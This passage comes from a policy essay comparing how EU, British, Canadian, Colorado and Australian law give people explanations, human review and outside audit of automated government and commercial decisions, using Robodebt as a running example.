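Daly's *Accountable Automated Decision-making* argued in 2023 that EU data protection law gave people no separate right to an explanation, only high-level information about how a system worked. The Court of Justice read the law more generously in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and the court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

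Giving the person affected a complicated formula would not be enough to explain the decision, but showing her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then decides how much she can see.

Article 86 of the AI Act extends the right to explanation to decisions in which a person made the final choice. Someone adversely affected by a decision based on the output of a high-risk system can ask the organisation what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and it does not oblige the organisation to reconsider the decision.

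People cannot count on the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act before 2 December 2027, because it depends on a system being high-risk under rules that have been postponed. The European Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. National Law Review reports that the amendment postponed the obligations for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. If an official relies on a risk score to refuse someone a benefit in March 2027, that person may have no right to an explanation under either EU law.

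In Canada, a federal department completes a questionnaire about its own system, and the answers place the system at one of four impact levels. The level determines how much the department must explain. For common, low-impact decisions, a general page of questions and answers is enough. At the higher levels, the department must explain each refusal, and a person must make the final decision.

Daly points out that Robodebt might not have qualified as high-impact, because its effects were reversible. A refund can reverse a debt, but not two years of worry or a missed rent payment. A department that underestimates the harm of its own program can therefore give itself lighter duties.

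Colorado will require organisations to describe an adverse decision and the system's role in it within 30 days. On request, they will also have to name the system and its developer and disclose the types and sources of data used. In August the Colorado Attorney General (2026) published draft rules that would also require organisations to give the main reasons for the decision, including any factor that led to automatic refusal, such as a credit score of 580.

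That last requirement could expose rule errors as well as case errors. Everyone refused because of the same cut-off would receive the same reason, so a lawyer or journalist who collected a few notices could check the cut-off against the law.

### Back to the same organisation

If an automated decision is based on a contract or on consent, Article 22 gives the person affected three rights against the organisation that made it: to obtain human intervention, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. If legislation authorises the decision instead, as it may for a welfare agency, that legislation must contain "suitable measures" to protect people. Daly notes that a wide variety of safeguards could qualify.

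The British Act is more uniform. Whenever an organisation makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, it must give the person information about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention.

Since 19 June 2026, the Act has also required organisations to handle complaints about their use of personal data. They have to make complaining easy, for example with an online form, and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. They must then investigate and report the outcome "without undue delay", but there is no fixed deadline. This duty covers every organisation that decides how to use personal data, whether or not it uses automation.

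A data complaint works well for correcting wrong facts. If Nadia lived in Britain, she could complain that her file contained somebody else's payslip, and the organisation would have to deal with the inaccurate data. A data complaint would be less suited to challenging the remaining $1,140, because that dispute is about how social security law treats her wages. She could complain that using her data to claim an unlawful debt is itself unlawful, but the staff who handle data complaints are unlikely to overrule the department's reading of benefits law.

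Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have given people a right to appeal an adverse decision, but the legislature replaced the act before it took effect. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains that the appeal became a right to human review. The new law defines the review more fully, requiring a reviewer who has authority to override the decision, considers the available evidence, understands the system's limits and does not simply default to its output. But the organisation chooses the reviewer and must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

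The August draft included stronger safeguards for this reviewer's independence. Whenever feasible, the reviewer would have to be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. Management could not steer or punish the reviewer, and no automated system could assist. The organisation would have 45 days to answer and, where possible, would have to suspend the decision in the meantime.

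An example in the draft shows how such a reviewer could still miss a rule error. A shop refuses someone a store card because their credit score is below its cut-off. The reviewer finds that the program worked as expected and confirms the refusal without examining any other evidence. A reviewer could confirm the rest of Nadia's debt in the same way. The draft calls for a fuller review when a request suggests that the program considered the wrong factors, but to make such a request, Nadia would first have to find out about the spreading method.

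If a Colorado organisation refuses a review, the person cannot sue under the new law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, normally after giving the organisation 60 days to correct any violation that can be corrected. For the 2026–27 budget year, the legislature provided US$46,190 and assumed that the attorney general's department would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. That might be enough to pursue a few serious cases, but not to check whether reviewers across the state are doing their job.

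### Outsiders who can change a result

People in the EU and Britain can complain to a data protection regulator or go to court. The regulator can order an organisation to comply with data protection law or stop using a person's data. It does not decide whether somebody should get a benefit or a loan, although an order to correct the data may force the organisation to decide again.

Canada's directive creates no new appeal, but it requires departments to tell people about the existing ways to challenge a decision. After that, the courts can sometimes help. Daly describes a 2022 case in which a tribunal had cancelled two people's refugee status after comparing their photographs with those of Kenyan students. The two suspected that officials had used facial recognition, which misidentifies Black women especially often. The Federal Court quashed the decision, mainly because the tribunal had given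 inadequate reasons for not inquiring into the use of the software.

The court could act because the two people had guessed that software was behind the photographs. Normally, a Canadian court considers only the information the decision-maker had, which may include nothing about how the software works. Daly adds that courts rarely review how an agency chooses whom to investigate, partly because people cannot get the evidence. The Dutch parents faced the same problem with their risk scores.

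The AI Act is even less help to someone who wants a decision changed. Article 85 lets anyone who thinks an organisation has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces it. The authority considers the complaint in its enforcement work and can order an organisation to correct or withdraw a system, but it does not remake the decision that prompted the complaint.

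### Outsiders who can examine the system

EU data protection authorities can audit an organisation without a complaint. The Dutch authority found that the childcare model used nationality unlawfully, a problem no parent had raised on appeal. But because such authorities deal with data, they would be less likely to notice that the "all or nothing" rule was based on a misreading of the Childcare Act.

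The British regulator can also inspect organisations, and the 2025 Act lets it require an organisation to commission a report from an approved expert. Such a report could be especially useful where the regulator's own staff do not understand a model.

Article 77 of the AI Act lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain the documents that the Act requires for an Annex III system. If the documents do not show whether the system has violated someone's rights, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests. For example, an equality body could ask for a test of whether a welfare model gives foreign applicants higher risk scores than other applicants whose files are otherwise identical.

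The Commission's 2025 proposal would have these bodies request documents through the market surveillance authority instead of directly from the company. This would spare companies duplicate requests but add a step for an equality body that needed an answer quickly. Either way, Article 77, like Article 86, will be of little use until the Annex III rules apply in December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendment also gives the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, a larger enforcement role.

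A Canadian directive requires departments to have experts review higher-impact systems before using them, and to publish the review or a summary. Unlike an appeal, this review could catch an error before anyone receives a decision. But the department itself arranges the review, and Daly notes that the directive is not binding law and provides no sanctions. Canada revised the directive in 2025. A bill to regulate AI in the private sector lapsed in January of that year.

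Colorado's new law, by contrast, drops the 2024 act's requirement for impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Organisations must keep records for three years to show that they complied, but they no longer have to look for problems before people complain.

### What Australia has left undone

The Robodebt royal commission made two recommendations about automated decisions. Recommendation 17.1 was to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The commission said people should have a clear path to review, departments should explain on their websites how the automation works, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 was to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

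The Australian Government accepted both recommendations, but they were only to "consider" these changes, so it could accept them without promising to legislate. It still listed both as ongoing in November 2024, when the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework. The tribunal and Ombudsman reforms described earlier do not provide the general framework or the audit body.

A smaller change takes effect on 10 December 2026. Under a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act, organisations, including federal agencies, will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs and what kinds of personal information the programs use. This partly meets the commission's call for openness, but Daniel will not learn from a privacy policy that a program averaged his wages.

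Publishing the rules would have helped more with Robodebt than a clearer path to review. Anyone who knew social security law could have compared the averaging method with the statute without waiting for an appeal or finding a secret tribunal ruling. Agencies may reasonably withhold the signs they use to detect fraud, since publishing them could help people evade detection, but publishing the debt formula carries much less risk.

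The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommends that auditors check technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use, but not whether the program follows the statute. An auditor who kept to that list could repeat the Ombudsman's mistake of 2017. The government's response is somewhat broader, since it refers to use "in accordance with legislative protections".

### Cost, delay and duplicated regulators

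*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the US Chamber of Commerce's objections to Colorado's revised draft of 6 October. The Chamber says that the state had published no estimate of what the rules would cost businesses, that companies would see the final rules only shortly before 1 January, and that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" would not bind later enforcement. It wants at least 12 months after the final rules, or a staged start.

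The complaint about timing is fair, because a company cannot train reviewers to a standard that does not yet exist. But a full year's delay would leave people without a review in the meantime. The Chamber's fallback proposal, to phase in the duties starting with the most important, is better. The Chamber gives human review as an example of a duty that should come first.

The cost objection is weaker for review itself. The statute already limits the duty to what is commercially reasonable, and the August draft would take account of an organisation's size and the added cost of review. The organisation would have to prove that a review was unreasonable. If someone faced a severe and irreversible loss of a basic need such as housing, the draft would presume a review was reasonable.

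Crenshaw also objects to the October draft's presumption that a system's output materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the output and reached the same result. The rules would thus treat a careful reviewer who agrees with a correct system like one who simply followed it. But the organisation could rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review, such as a provisional answer the reviewer recorded before seeing the output.

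The Chamber also wants Colorado to exclude programs that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as eligibility thresholds, because they exercise no discretion of their own. This request would do more damage, since it would exclude programs like Robodebt.

Consumer groups think the draft is too lenient. In October EPIC told the attorney general that many of the rules would let organisations keep avoiding responsibility for harm. The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by xAI could delay the law, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the start date.

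Businesses also complain about answering to several regulators for the same decision. A European bank's credit model could interest a data protection authority, a financial supervisor, an equality body and a market surveillance authority. Lawmakers have responded by using existing laws, bodies and notices. Article 86 applies only where other EU laws don't provide an equivalent right, Article 77 relies on existing rights bodies, and Colorado accepts the notices that lenders already send under federal law if they contain the required information. Australia could likewise give the audit job to an existing body, as recommendation 17.2 allows.

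Reusing a notice saves work without disadvantaging the person who receives it. Exempting a whole industry because another regulator covers it is riskier, since that regulator may not offer the same review. Colorado's insurance exemption depends on rules about data and unfair discrimination, which do not necessarily entitle a customer to human review of a refused claim.

Another objection, from Daly, is that detailed legislation can become obsolete as technology changes. A duty to explain a decision or give an auditor access should stay useful longer than a list of technical tests. Canada's directive is easier to revise than a statute, but that flexibility does little to help a person whose case is decided by a department that ignores the directive.
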